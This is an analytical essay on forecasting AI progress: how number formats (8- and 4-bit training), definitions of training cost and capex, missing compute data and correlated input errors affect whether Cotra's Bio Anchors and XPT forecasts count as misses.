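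If a Rubin chip costs more than 2.6 times as much as a V100 did, 16-bit price-performance grew more slowly than Cotra's rate. In the fastest format, it grew faster than her rate unless a Rubin costs more than 23 times as much. The real price surely falls between these two thresholds, so whether she was too optimistic or too pessimistic depends only on the choice of format.

Sparsity affects the level of the headline figure more than its growth. It doubled the figure once, in 2020, but adds less now, because Rubin's sparse speed is only 1.4 times its dense speed. From the A100 to Rubin, the headline figure grew 80-fold, while the speed of the fastest dense format grew 112-fold.

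These are all top-end chips, which have become larger and more expensive. Across a wider range of hardware, Epoch AI finds that 16-bit speed has grown 36 percent a year. In announcing its hardware database, Epoch reported that raw operations per second have grown only about 20 percent a year, not counting gains from tensor cores and shorter formats.

Sticking to one format doesn't solve the problem, because chip makers stop improving formats that customers no longer want. From the B200 to Rubin, 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point speed both rose 3.9-fold, but 16-bit speed rose only 1.8-fold. 8-bit integer speed, which a forecaster in 2020 might have chosen as the future standard, fell by a factor of 18.

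### Training with 8 bits

A faster operation should count in full only if the resulting model is as good. For years, developers typically trained models in 16-bit formats and kept 32-bit copies of the most sensitive numbers. The H100 offered 8-bit floating-point operations from 2022, but according to DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no open-source large model was trained with them before DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024.

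The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained a model using 8-bit numbers. Earlier methods typically used one scale factor for a whole matrix, so one very large value could push many others toward zero. DeepSeek used a separate factor for every 128 activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers. DeepSeek also found that its chips kept only about 14 bits when adding up 8-bit products, which could cause errors of nearly 2 percent in a long sum. Its software therefore moved the partial sums to 32-bit storage after every 128 products. DeepSeek kept the attention mechanism, the input and output layers and a few other sensitive parts at higher precision.

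The loss on two smaller test models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training. DeepSeek didn't train a 16-bit version of the full model for comparison. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) treats the amount of custom software as evidence that earlier 8-bit methods weren't economical, and argues that new ones need rigorous tests of whether they match 16-bit training. The 8-bit gain was on the data sheet in 2022, but it took about two more years for a large open model to use it.

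### Training with 4 bits

In its NVFP4 paper, Nvidia reports training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with mostly 4-bit operations. The model's loss was less than 1 percent higher than an 8-bit version's for most of training, and slightly over 1.5 percent higher by the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model scored 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model was about three points worse at coding, which Nvidia suspects may be noise.

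The method relies partly on random rounding of gradients, the values used to update the network's weights. Always rounding 2.7 to 3 would push the weights in one direction over millions of steps. Instead, the chip rounds 2.7 to 3 with 70 percent probability and to 2 with 30 percent probability, so the average is still 2.7. About 16 percent of the main layers stayed at 16 bits because training broke down when all of them used 4 bits.

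Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several 4-bit methods and still needed some 16-bit layers. With every layer at 4 bits, training of an 8-billion-parameter model was stable for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. They also found that weaker methods often looked better than stronger ones early on, and that the ranking took well over 150 billion tokens to settle. Short, low-compute experiments are therefore a poor guide to what a 4-bit operation is worth.

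The largest published example of 4-bit training is Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. To estimate how much 4-bit training had increased the loss, Nvidia copied the model at three points during training, switched the copies to 16 bits and trained them for another 74 billion tokens. Their loss differed from the 4-bit model's by less than 0.4 percent on average. This test is a substitute for training a second model at 16 bits from the start, and it could miss damage that a late switch doesn't repair.

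### What a short operation is worth

The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues gives a rough way to convert these losses into compute. In that law, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.050, so if the shorter format raises the loss by a fraction d, matching the longer format's loss takes (1 + d)²⁰ times as much compute. An operation in the shorter format then counts as 1 ÷ (1 + d)²⁰ of one in the longer format.

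| Model | Formats compared | Extra loss | Value of one shorter operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's test models | 8-bit and 16-bit | under 0.25% | at least 0.95 |
| Nvidia, 12 billion parameters | 4-bit and 8-bit | about 1.5% | 0.74 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 8 billion | 4-bit and 16-bit | under 1.2% | at least 0.79 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 30 billion | 4-bit and 16-bit | under 0.81% | at least 0.85 |
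| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | 4-bit and 16-bit | under 0.4% | about 0.92 |

One experiment in the NVFP4 paper can be used to check the formula. An 8-billion-parameter model had about 2.5 percent extra loss with MXFP4, an older 4-bit format, and 1.5 percent with NVFP4. The formula predicts that MXFP4 would need 22 percent more compute to match NVFP4, but it needed 36 percent more tokens. If the formula understates the extra compute needed by the same proportion elsewhere, the value of a 4-bit operation falls to between 0.6 and 0.9 of a 16-bit one, while an 8-bit operation would still be worth more than 0.9.

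Keeping some layers at 16 bits reduces the gain from 4-bit training more than the extra loss does. On a B200, 4-bit operations are four times as fast as 16-bit ones. If 15 percent of the work stays at 16 bits, training takes 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 = 0.36 of the original time, a 2.8-fold gain. With Nemotron's value of 0.92 per operation, the gain drops to about 2.5-fold.

On Rubin, the same calculation reduces the advertised gain from 8.75 to 3.7, which is less than the 4.2 from doing everything at 8 bits. Keeping the sensitive layers at 8 bits, which the NVFP4 paper suggests may be enough, would raise the gain to about 7. All of these figures are somewhat too high because they leave out attention and the other parts that stay at higher precision.

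### Counting bits or counting results

One proposed remedy is to weight each operation by the number of bits it works on. Epoch AI uses such a measure, Total Processing Performance, in its data on chip performance per dollar. On the H100 and the B200, all the tensor-core floating-point formats in the table give the same total, so the choice of format doesn't affect the result. It does on Rubin, because the 8-bit and 4-bit totals are more than twice the 16-bit total. Using Rubin's higher total, speed grew 70-fold from the V100 to Rubin. Under the same price assumption as before, price-performance grew 1.37-fold a year, close to both Cotra's 1.32 and the 1.4 that Alexander took from Epoch AI.

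Counting bits is simple and requires only a data sheet, but it measures how much data the chip processes, not how good a model the developer gets. It counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, though the training results suggest the 8-bit operation is worth at least nine-tenths as much.

The alternative is to count the 16-bit compute that would have produced the same model. Forecasts need this figure, but estimating it requires expensive comparison runs, and the answer changes as methods improve. Whichever count forecasters use, they should say which FLOP a figure refers to. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that laws that set limits in FLOP should do the same.

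In Epoch AI's test, A × I × F > T, a forecaster can count the benefit of shorter numbers in either FLOP per dollar (F) or the algorithmic gain (A). The product is the same, so the forecast date is too. The date will be wrong if the forecaster counts the benefit in both places or in neither. For example, a forecaster counts it twice by taking F from a 4-bit data sheet and A from a study that credits low-precision training as an algorithmic improvement.

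### The XPT's price question

The XPT's question about the price of one GFLOPS (a billion operations per second) "with a widely-used processor" doesn't specify a number format. Hadshar writes that further reductions in precision were not relevant to the question and that participants didn't take them into account, but the wording alone doesn't exclude them. An H100 is 59 times cheaper per GFLOPS by its headline figure than by its ordinary 32-bit speed, while the top of the superforecasters' 90 percent range for 2024 was only about four times the bottom.

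A difference in number format probably doesn't explain the sixfold gap between Epoch AI's figure for 2023 and the superforecasters' median. It could account for the entire gap if Epoch AI had counted 16-bit operations and the participants 32-bit ones. But a reader commenting on Epoch AI's announcement of its trends dashboard asked for lower-precision figures because models like Chinchilla were trained at 16 bits, which suggests that the published figures were for 32 bits. The participants admitted that they had used faulty data, which better explains the miss.

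### Cotra's allowance for 8-bit computation

Cotra foresaw the change in her 2020 report, where she wrote that deep learning could gain "a factor of ~2" from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit computation, and another factor of about 3 from moving less data around the chip. She expected specialized chips to bring a one-time improvement within five to ten years. In 2022, the H100 offered 8-bit operations exactly twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek used 8-bit operations in 2024.

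Judging by Grok 4, her forecast for 2025 was still too low by a factor of about 2.5. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million chip-hours, which implies about 565 trillion operations per second on each H100. That is 57 percent of the chip's 16-bit speed or 29 percent of its 8-bit speed. Reaching 57 percent would be unusually efficient for such a large run, so xAI may have used 8-bit operations for at least part of it. If it used them throughout, the format explains a factor of 2 of the 2.5, or about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. The share she didn't foresee is smaller, because her forecast already allowed for some gain from 8-bit chips.

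She didn't include 4-bit training in that allowance. Rubin runs 4-bit operations 8.75 times as fast as 16-bit ones, which is over four times the gain she expected from shorter number formats. Even counted in full, the extra factor of 4.4 would bring her date forward by less than two years at her growth rates.

Shorter formats also can't keep adding to growth in FLOP per dollar for long. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. If the 16-bit trend continues but the gains from shorter formats stop, a forecaster who extrapolates the fastest-format trend from 2026 will overestimate FLOP per dollar in 2036 by a factor of 11.

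## Other measured quantities whose meaning changed

Whether an input fell outside its stated range can depend on how cost and training are defined, as well as on the number format. The cost of a training run can vary twentyfold depending on which expenses are included, and it is no longer obvious which computation counts as training.

### The cost of a training run

When a run ends, the developer still has the chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, therefore charge the run only for the value the chips lose while it lasts:

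chip cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The 0.32 comes from assuming that existing chips lose value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year as hardware improves. At that rate, a three-month run on new chips uses up about 8 percent of their value. The rate is based on 32-bit operations, and counting shorter number formats would raise both the rate and the estimated cost of the run.

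| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, final run, depreciation and energy | $40 million |
| GPT-4, final run, rental price | $78 million |
| GPT-4, purchase of all the hardware | $800 million |
| GPT-4.5, final run, rental price | about $400 million |
| OpenAI, research and training compute in 2024 | about $5 billion |
| OpenAI, all compute in 2024 | about $7 billion |

Epoch AI's two cost estimates for Grok 4 both came to $490 million, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both use the same estimate of chip-hours. If that estimate is wrong, both costs are wrong by almost the same proportion.

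The GPT-4.5 figure comes from Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000), run length (90 to 165 days) and hourly price per chip ($1.50 to $3). Multiplying the geometric midpoints gives about $390 million. If the three errors are independent, the 80 percent range is roughly $200 million to $750 million. A rental price is appropriate because OpenAI owned few chips in 2024.

GPT-4.5's training run probably ended in September 2024, so it is a good test of the XPT superforecasters' range for the cost of the largest run by the end of that year. GPT-4's cost was inside or outside the range depending on the costing method, but even the low estimate for GPT-4.5 is almost three times the range's upper limit of $70 million. The result for Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025 depends more on which costs are counted. Grok 4's final run cost about half the forecast amount, while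 OpenAI's spending on research and training compute a year earlier was five times the forecast amount. Cotra meant a single run, so the Grok 4 figure is the fair comparison.

The $5 billion depends partly on an accounting choice. Press reports of OpenAI's investor documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion, bringing the total to $5 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures include a projection for the last quarter.

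*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had published accounts before going public. Final runs took 9.6 percent of research and training compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, so total spending was 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs. All three companies appear to be above the 90 percent range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues gave for a similar multiplier, but that range was for the compute behind one model, while Denain and Wu count a whole company's spending in dollars, including spending on models it never released. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they take a larger share of the money than of the FLOP.

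The compute used in a final training run and a company's total spending on research and training compute can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster could cite either number as evidence about "training spending".

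Growth rates are usually safer to compare than levels, provided the definition stays the same. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew 2.4-fold a year when measured as depreciation and energy, and 2.5-fold when measured as either rental or purchase costs. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rental costs grew about 2.2-fold a year. Comparing GPT-4's $40 million with OpenAI's $5 billion would give a 125-fold increase in about two years, nearly all of it due to the change of definition.

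### What counts as training compute

In 2020, nearly all training compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for preparing the training data. Epoch AI adds up the FLOP from pretraining and later training without weighting them. It leaves out the compute that other models use to write synthetic data and the compute used to train reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

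How much this matters depends on what is missing. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about a fifth as much. If a model used 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and did both in these proportions, its total could be 1 times 10²⁶ FLOP counting only pretraining, 1.2 times with reinforcement learning added, or 1.45 times with synthetic data as well. At recent rates, training compute grows by that full difference in about three months, which is negligible in a forecast covering decades. Leaving out the compute for the larger model behind a distilled one can matter far more.

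Epoch AI objects to combining pretraining and reasoning-training compute in a single total, mainly because a FLOP of reasoning training can add much more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, as it did for o1. A forecaster who applies a 2020 scaling law to that total will underestimate the model's capability.

Figures from Anthropic show that models with similar pretraining losses can differ in capability. In response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the company's pretraining losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130,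 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The comparison between companies is loose because they measure loss on different text.

METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital, but measures of capability haven't sped up to match. So a forecast of "AI progress" for 2026 could look far too slow or about right, depending on whether progress is measured by loss or by test scores.

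### Leases in capex

Technology companies define capex in different ways. Suppose a company signs a ten-year finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase on credit, for a data center worth $10 billion. Microsoft would count the full $10 billion when the lease begins. Meta would count the repayments as it makes them. Alphabet and Oracle would count nothing, because they report only cash purchases.

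Epoch AI rebuilt the series from the companies' regulatory filings, adding new finance leases to cash purchases for all five hyperscalers. The rebuilt series still excludes operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rentals. It grew 72 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 66 to 78 percent. A later Epoch AI analysis compared spending with cash flow, so it counted only cash purchases, because a new lease takes little cash at signing. By that measure, spending grew about 70 percent a year, so including finance leases hardly changes the trend.

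New leases have more effect on the level, and partly explain why Epoch AI's total for 2025 was up to a fifth higher than Vanguard's. That difference is too small to account for the error in analysts' forecasts for 2026, which were made at the start of 2025 and were too low by a factor of about two and a half. But it makes Epoch AI's success less impressive. Its projection for 2026 nearly matched Vanguard's total, but included new leases. Measured Epoch AI's way, the 2026 total is probably higher, which would make the projection somewhat too low.

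Company guidance has the same problem. Microsoft's guidance was higher than analysts' estimates because it included items such as finance leases (FactSet, 2026). Part of the analysts' apparent underestimate is therefore a difference in what the two figures count.

### Algorithmic progress at what?

The XPT superforecasters' answers about ImageNet imply progress of about 1.5-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues found roughly sixfold a year for general capability. The superforecasters could be exactly right about image classification, but a compute model that applied their rate to general capability would still be using one about four times too low.

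The error comes from using an answer about one task in a model that needs progress on all tasks. The organizers probably chose ImageNet because its published record would let someone score the answers later. Participants who answered the question as written did nothing wrong, but their answers are weak evidence about language models.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain can also depend on the size of the training run, so naming the task isn't enough to specify it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their gains every few months, which would keep this effect small in their internal figures. The effect could be larger in a comparison with a decade-old baseline.

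### Missing data

Many of the latest outcomes are unknown. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 27 were closed systems, whose developers don't release the weights. Training compute was missing for 19 of the closed systems, including all those from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven systems had both, too few to say much about how compute and time horizons are related.

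Costa chose the systems for the audit, so the proportions don't describe the whole industry. But the gaps aren't random, because they depend on which companies disclose compute and when. A trend fitted to the remaining systems increasingly describes open models and old closed ones.

Costa also found that, across seven models METR tested on both versions of its tasks, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. This change in measurement is enough to account for the difference between METR's doubling times of 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. With only seven models, though, the interval around the 2.3 estimate is wide, and its lower end implies almost no difference between the versions.

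When a developer publishes nothing about a model's compute, outsiders can estimate it from test scores. Epoch AI fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses it to estimate compute for the others. On models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method also overestimates compute by more as time passes, because newer models need less compute to reach the same score as the older models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI declined to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason, and labeled its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

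In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

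Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates, replied that he had put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, equivalent to a run on about 50,000 H100s. He now suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit operations and half as much hardware. Each correction would halve the count, making it four times lower overall, but the first concerns the number format rather than the amount of hardware.

Kaplan's statement weakens several claims about compute forecasts. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a Claude model released in mid-2026 with less than 10²⁶ used under five times as much. Compute therefore grew at most 1.6-fold a year between the two releases, slower than the 1.8-fold that Cotra expected for physical compute. The largest runs grew much faster, so whether compute beat her forecast depends on whether we measure those runs, which are what she forecast, or the typical frontier model.

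Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is only 25 percent above the 4 × 10²⁶ implied by Cotra's forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI based the estimate on chip-hours, not test scores, so Kaplan's correction doesn't apply to it directly, but xAI's statements were vague enough that the estimate could be off by that much.

Overestimating a model's compute also leads to underestimating algorithmic progress, because the two together account for the model's observed capability. Suppose outsiders overestimated a new model's compute threefold but had the right figure for a model from two years earlier. Algorithmic progress over those two years would then be three times what they estimated, so an estimate of sixfold per year should have been about tenfold. The error doesn't affect the estimate of effective compute, only how much of it is attributed to algorithms.

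Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate their compute. This would help separate the compute used for final runs from the compute used for experiments, but only if other companies published their allocations too.

### Telling a miss from a changed definition

Checking a suspected miss means calculating the outcome under each definition the forecaster's wording allows, then moving each outcome toward the forecast by its likely measurement error. If even the closest outcome is still outside the range, or far from a point estimate, the miss is real. If some definitions give a miss and others don't, the verdict depends on which one the forecaster meant. If nobody has measured the quantity under any of these definitions, the forecast can't be scored yet.

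| Forecast | Closest permitted outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters: largest run by end of 2024 costs at most $70 million | about $100 million, halving the low estimate for GPT-4.5 in case owned chips are cheaper | real miss |
| Analysts at start of 2025: about $314 billion of capex in 2026 | $777 billion, leaving out some leases | real miss |
| Cotra: largest run of 2025 uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the Grok 4 estimate is 25 percent too high | no clear miss |
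| XPT superforecasters: algorithmic progress as an input to Bio Anchors | none, since the question covered only ImageNet | no score |

The test can't settle a forecast worded as loosely as the XPT's price question, which named no number format.

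## Why several inputs missed in the same direction

Changed definitions explain some apparent misses, but most of the real misses were in the same direction. Training costs, capex, run length and algorithmic progress all exceeded forecasters' assumptions. Astral Codex Ten calls it unfortunate that the smaller errors in Bio Anchors went in the same direction as the large one. Luck probably mattered less than that implies, because the inputs affect one another and the same people estimated all of them.

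### How one cause moves several inputs

A more capable model attracts customers and investors. Developers spend the money on chips, longer training runs and experiments that help researchers find better algorithms. Larger runs and better algorithms make the next model more capable, which brings in more money. Forecasts can also attract money before the model exists. *GATE* simulates a loop of this kind, but in Bio Anchors the growth inputs are separate settings, so raising spending leaves algorithmic progress unchanged.

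Price-performance is less closely tied to the other inputs, since a boom funds chip research but also lets chip makers charge more. Errors can also offset each other. For 2025, Cotra's overestimate of spending nearly canceled her underestimate of how much compute a dollar would buy.

AI now does some of the research itself, so more capable AI can speed up algorithmic progress directly. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR attributed 80 percent of the company's acceleration to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labor alone raises progress by 46 percent, while doubling both inputs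 doubles it. Allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under half. Outsiders can't easily settle how much AI contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A single jump in capability can therefore be attributed to several inputs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers whether Anthropic had done an unusually large training run or AI had made its researchers faster. Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times more, which suggests it was about five times larger.

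### Evidence that compute improves algorithms

The link from compute to algorithms is the hardest to establish. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the algorithmic gain, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that experiments help more. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, and the gap from that rate halves in a matter of months. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth halves the growth of the time horizon. If research labor is added to the second equation, halving compute growth cuts time horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of half.

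Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon, both on logarithmic scales, explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared. But this tests only the first equation. Because the algorithms in each family are fixed, the comparison can't test their assumption that experiments improve algorithms.

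*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute in the experiments that introduced each one. When innovations that needed almost no compute are left out, the compute used grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Chip price-performance grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't account for all of the growth in compute.

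However, researchers may use more compute just because they have more chips. A quarter of the innovations took negligible compute, and about half would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run, or on eight H100 chips. The experiments for the original Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 took to train. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the totals leave out failures, and he couldn't include the private work of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

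Gundlach and colleagues found that more compute can also raise measured algorithmic progress without any new ideas. Their 63 percent yearly gain over the LSTM assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year. At the 1.8-fold growth that Cotra expected, the gain would be 23 percent. Someone who underestimated compute growth would therefore also underestimate this kind of algorithmic progress. Davidson proposes removing the effect by training the new algorithms with the previous year's compute. In his invented example, this lowers the measured yearly gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold.

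Estimates from company data conflict on how easily labor can replace compute for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labor rises when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. A value above 1 means that companies can easily replace one with the other, and a value near 0 means that they need both in fixed proportions. The basic model gave 2.58. An alternative that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

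The near-zero result doesn't necessarily support a strong link between investment and algorithms. If research compute and training runs grow at the same rate, a company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before, so the extra compute doesn't speed up progress. Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio between the two for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, so their data can't show how often this happens.

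### The case for data and ideas

If researchers improve models mainly through better data or ideas that take little compute to develop, a boom in compute shouldn't raise algorithmic progress much. In the small-scale experiments of *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, newer data contributed more than newer training recipes. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is probably the reason. DeepSeek-V3 also used relatively little training compute. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

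The link is weaker in these examples, but it still exists. DeepSeek's most helpful innovations work best at large scale. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on better data. Finding better data can also take compute, since a researcher may have to train models on several datasets to see which works best. Capability can help algorithms too. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* gives the example of reinforcement learning, which began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward on their own.

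*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers labor, several kinds of compute and data as possible bottlenecks. A spending boom relieves all of them to some extent, so spending and algorithmic progress should rise together even if compute isn't the main constraint. The correlation is probably positive, but its size is very uncertain.

### What correlation does to a 90 percent range

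Suppose that a forecast multiplies four inputs, and that the error in each input's logarithm has a standard deviation of s. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the sum is

variance = 4s² + 12rs² = 4s²(1 + 3r)

The first term comes from the four inputs separately, and the second from their six pairs, each counted twice. A forecaster who assumes that r is zero gets a standard deviation of 2s and a 90 percent range that extends 3.29s on each side of the middle. If r is really 0.5, the standard deviation is 3.16s, so the same range extends 1.04 standard deviations on each side and covers 70 percent of outcomes.

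In the table, each input has a 90 percent range of a factor of two either way.

| True correlation | Outcomes inside the range computed with r = 0 | Outcomes above its top | Correct 90% range for the product, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 99% | 0.5% | factor of 2.4 |
| 0 | 90% | 5% | factor of 4 |
| 0.25 | 79% | 11% | factor of 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 15% | factor of 9 |
| 1 | 59% | 21% | factor of 16 |

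Every input range in this example is correct. The forecaster is overconfident about the product only because the simulation draws the inputs independently. A modeler can correct this by drawing one shared value z in each run and giving each input the error s × (√r × z + √(1 − r) × e), where z and each input's own e are independent draws with a standard deviation of 1.

The equations of Whitfill and colleagues suggest a rough value of r for compute growth and algorithmic progress. In these equations, an error in compute growth changes algorithmic growth by λ/β times as much. If the two growth rates are equally uncertain, λ/β is also their correlation. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so r is about 0.95 if compute is the only input to research. If labor accounts for two-thirds of research input, as in the same estimate, r drops to about 0.31. Neither figure applies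 to the other pairs of inputs, and a single boom provides too little data to measure their correlations.

A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should therefore expect algorithmic progress to slow too, and will underestimate both if the slowdown doesn't happen. With these multipliers, a forecaster who assumed that compute would grow 1.8-fold a year instead of the actual 3.6-fold would set the algorithmic rate too low by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9. Cotra's rate was too low by a factor of 2.3, but she didn't derive it from compute growth. The image-recognition record she used came from years when compute was growing quickly, so this link can't be the main reason for her miss.

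### Errors that forecasters share

Inputs can also miss together because the forecasters made related mistakes. Cotra and the XPT superforecasters both relied on the same ImageNet record for algorithmic progress, and many XPT participants took chip prices from the same outdated article. Davidson's model updated Cotra's Bio Anchors and had the same 1.3-fold algorithmic rate, so the agreement between the two models provides little independent confirmation.

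Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove an error that they share. If n forecasts are equally uncertain and their errors have correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. With 31 superforecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.9. Discussion can raise the correlation when people defer to one another, as may have happened when the XPT experts lowered their estimates of training costs.

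Small cautious adjustments compound when a forecaster makes them to several inputs. If a forecaster lowers four yearly growth multiples by 10 percent each to be safe, their product falls by 34 percent, and after five years the forecast of effective compute is too low by a factor of about eight. Cotra leaned toward slower algorithmic progress, where she saw "massive room for judgment", and her 2022 price corrections all lowered her estimates of what compute costs. But her forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 wasn't cautious, so she didn't lean the same way on every input.

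The safer direction to err depends on what the forecaster fears. Someone worried about sounding sensational will assume slow progress, while someone preparing for dangerous AI might prefer to assume that it comes early.

### Did forecasters protect a respectable conclusion?

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that "social pressures and vibes" had largely settled Cotra's date in advance. The commenter argued that if she had used a faster algorithmic rate, she would have changed some other parameter to keep the result reasonable. This was an accusation of motivated reasoning, not deliberate deception. The commenter noted that Cotra later moved her date in the same direction as general opinion, and that she attributed the change mostly to thinking and conversations, not to events. But opinion shifted most when ChatGPT came out, and she had made that change before then.

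A reply in the thread pointed out that Cotra had little choice about algorithmic progress because only one suitable study existed. The commenter answered that her 2022 update made about five other changes that moved the forecast date earlier, so the model had room for adjustment.

That shows only that she could have tuned the model. Dated drafts would be better evidence of whether she did. If she was protecting a forecast date, the drafts should often show that when a change moved the date, she made an offsetting change soon after seeing the new result. Honest errors from a shared source would not produce that pattern. Modelers could rule out tuning in advance by fixing their inputs before running the model, or by getting them from people who don't know what date the inputs imply.

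The XPT came close to such a test, because Hadshar calculated the date only after the superforecasters had given their inputs. The resulting date was even later than Cotra's. So forecasters can choose inputs that are too slow without adjusting them to reach a date, although social pressure could still have affected each answer separately. The suspicion may be right, but reliance on poor sources explains the known errors at least as well.

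### Counting linked misses

Linked misses are weaker evidence about a forecaster's calibration than the same number of independent misses. Four inputs with a correlation of 0.5 contain as much information about the forecaster's typical bias as 1.6 independent inputs, by the formula for averages. If we record only whether each result landed above the 95th percentile, the four count as about 2.5 independent inputs, because results that share a cause often fall on opposite sides of that cutoff.

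Correlation also makes bad luck a more plausible explanation. If a calibrated forecaster's three inputs have a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero, the chance that at least two land above their 95th percentiles rises from 0.7 to 2.7 percent, and the chance that all three do rises to about 0.5 percent. Both outcomes are still unlikely, so a forecaster with three such misses was probably overconfident, but the misses are much weaker evidence of that than they would be if the inputs were independent.

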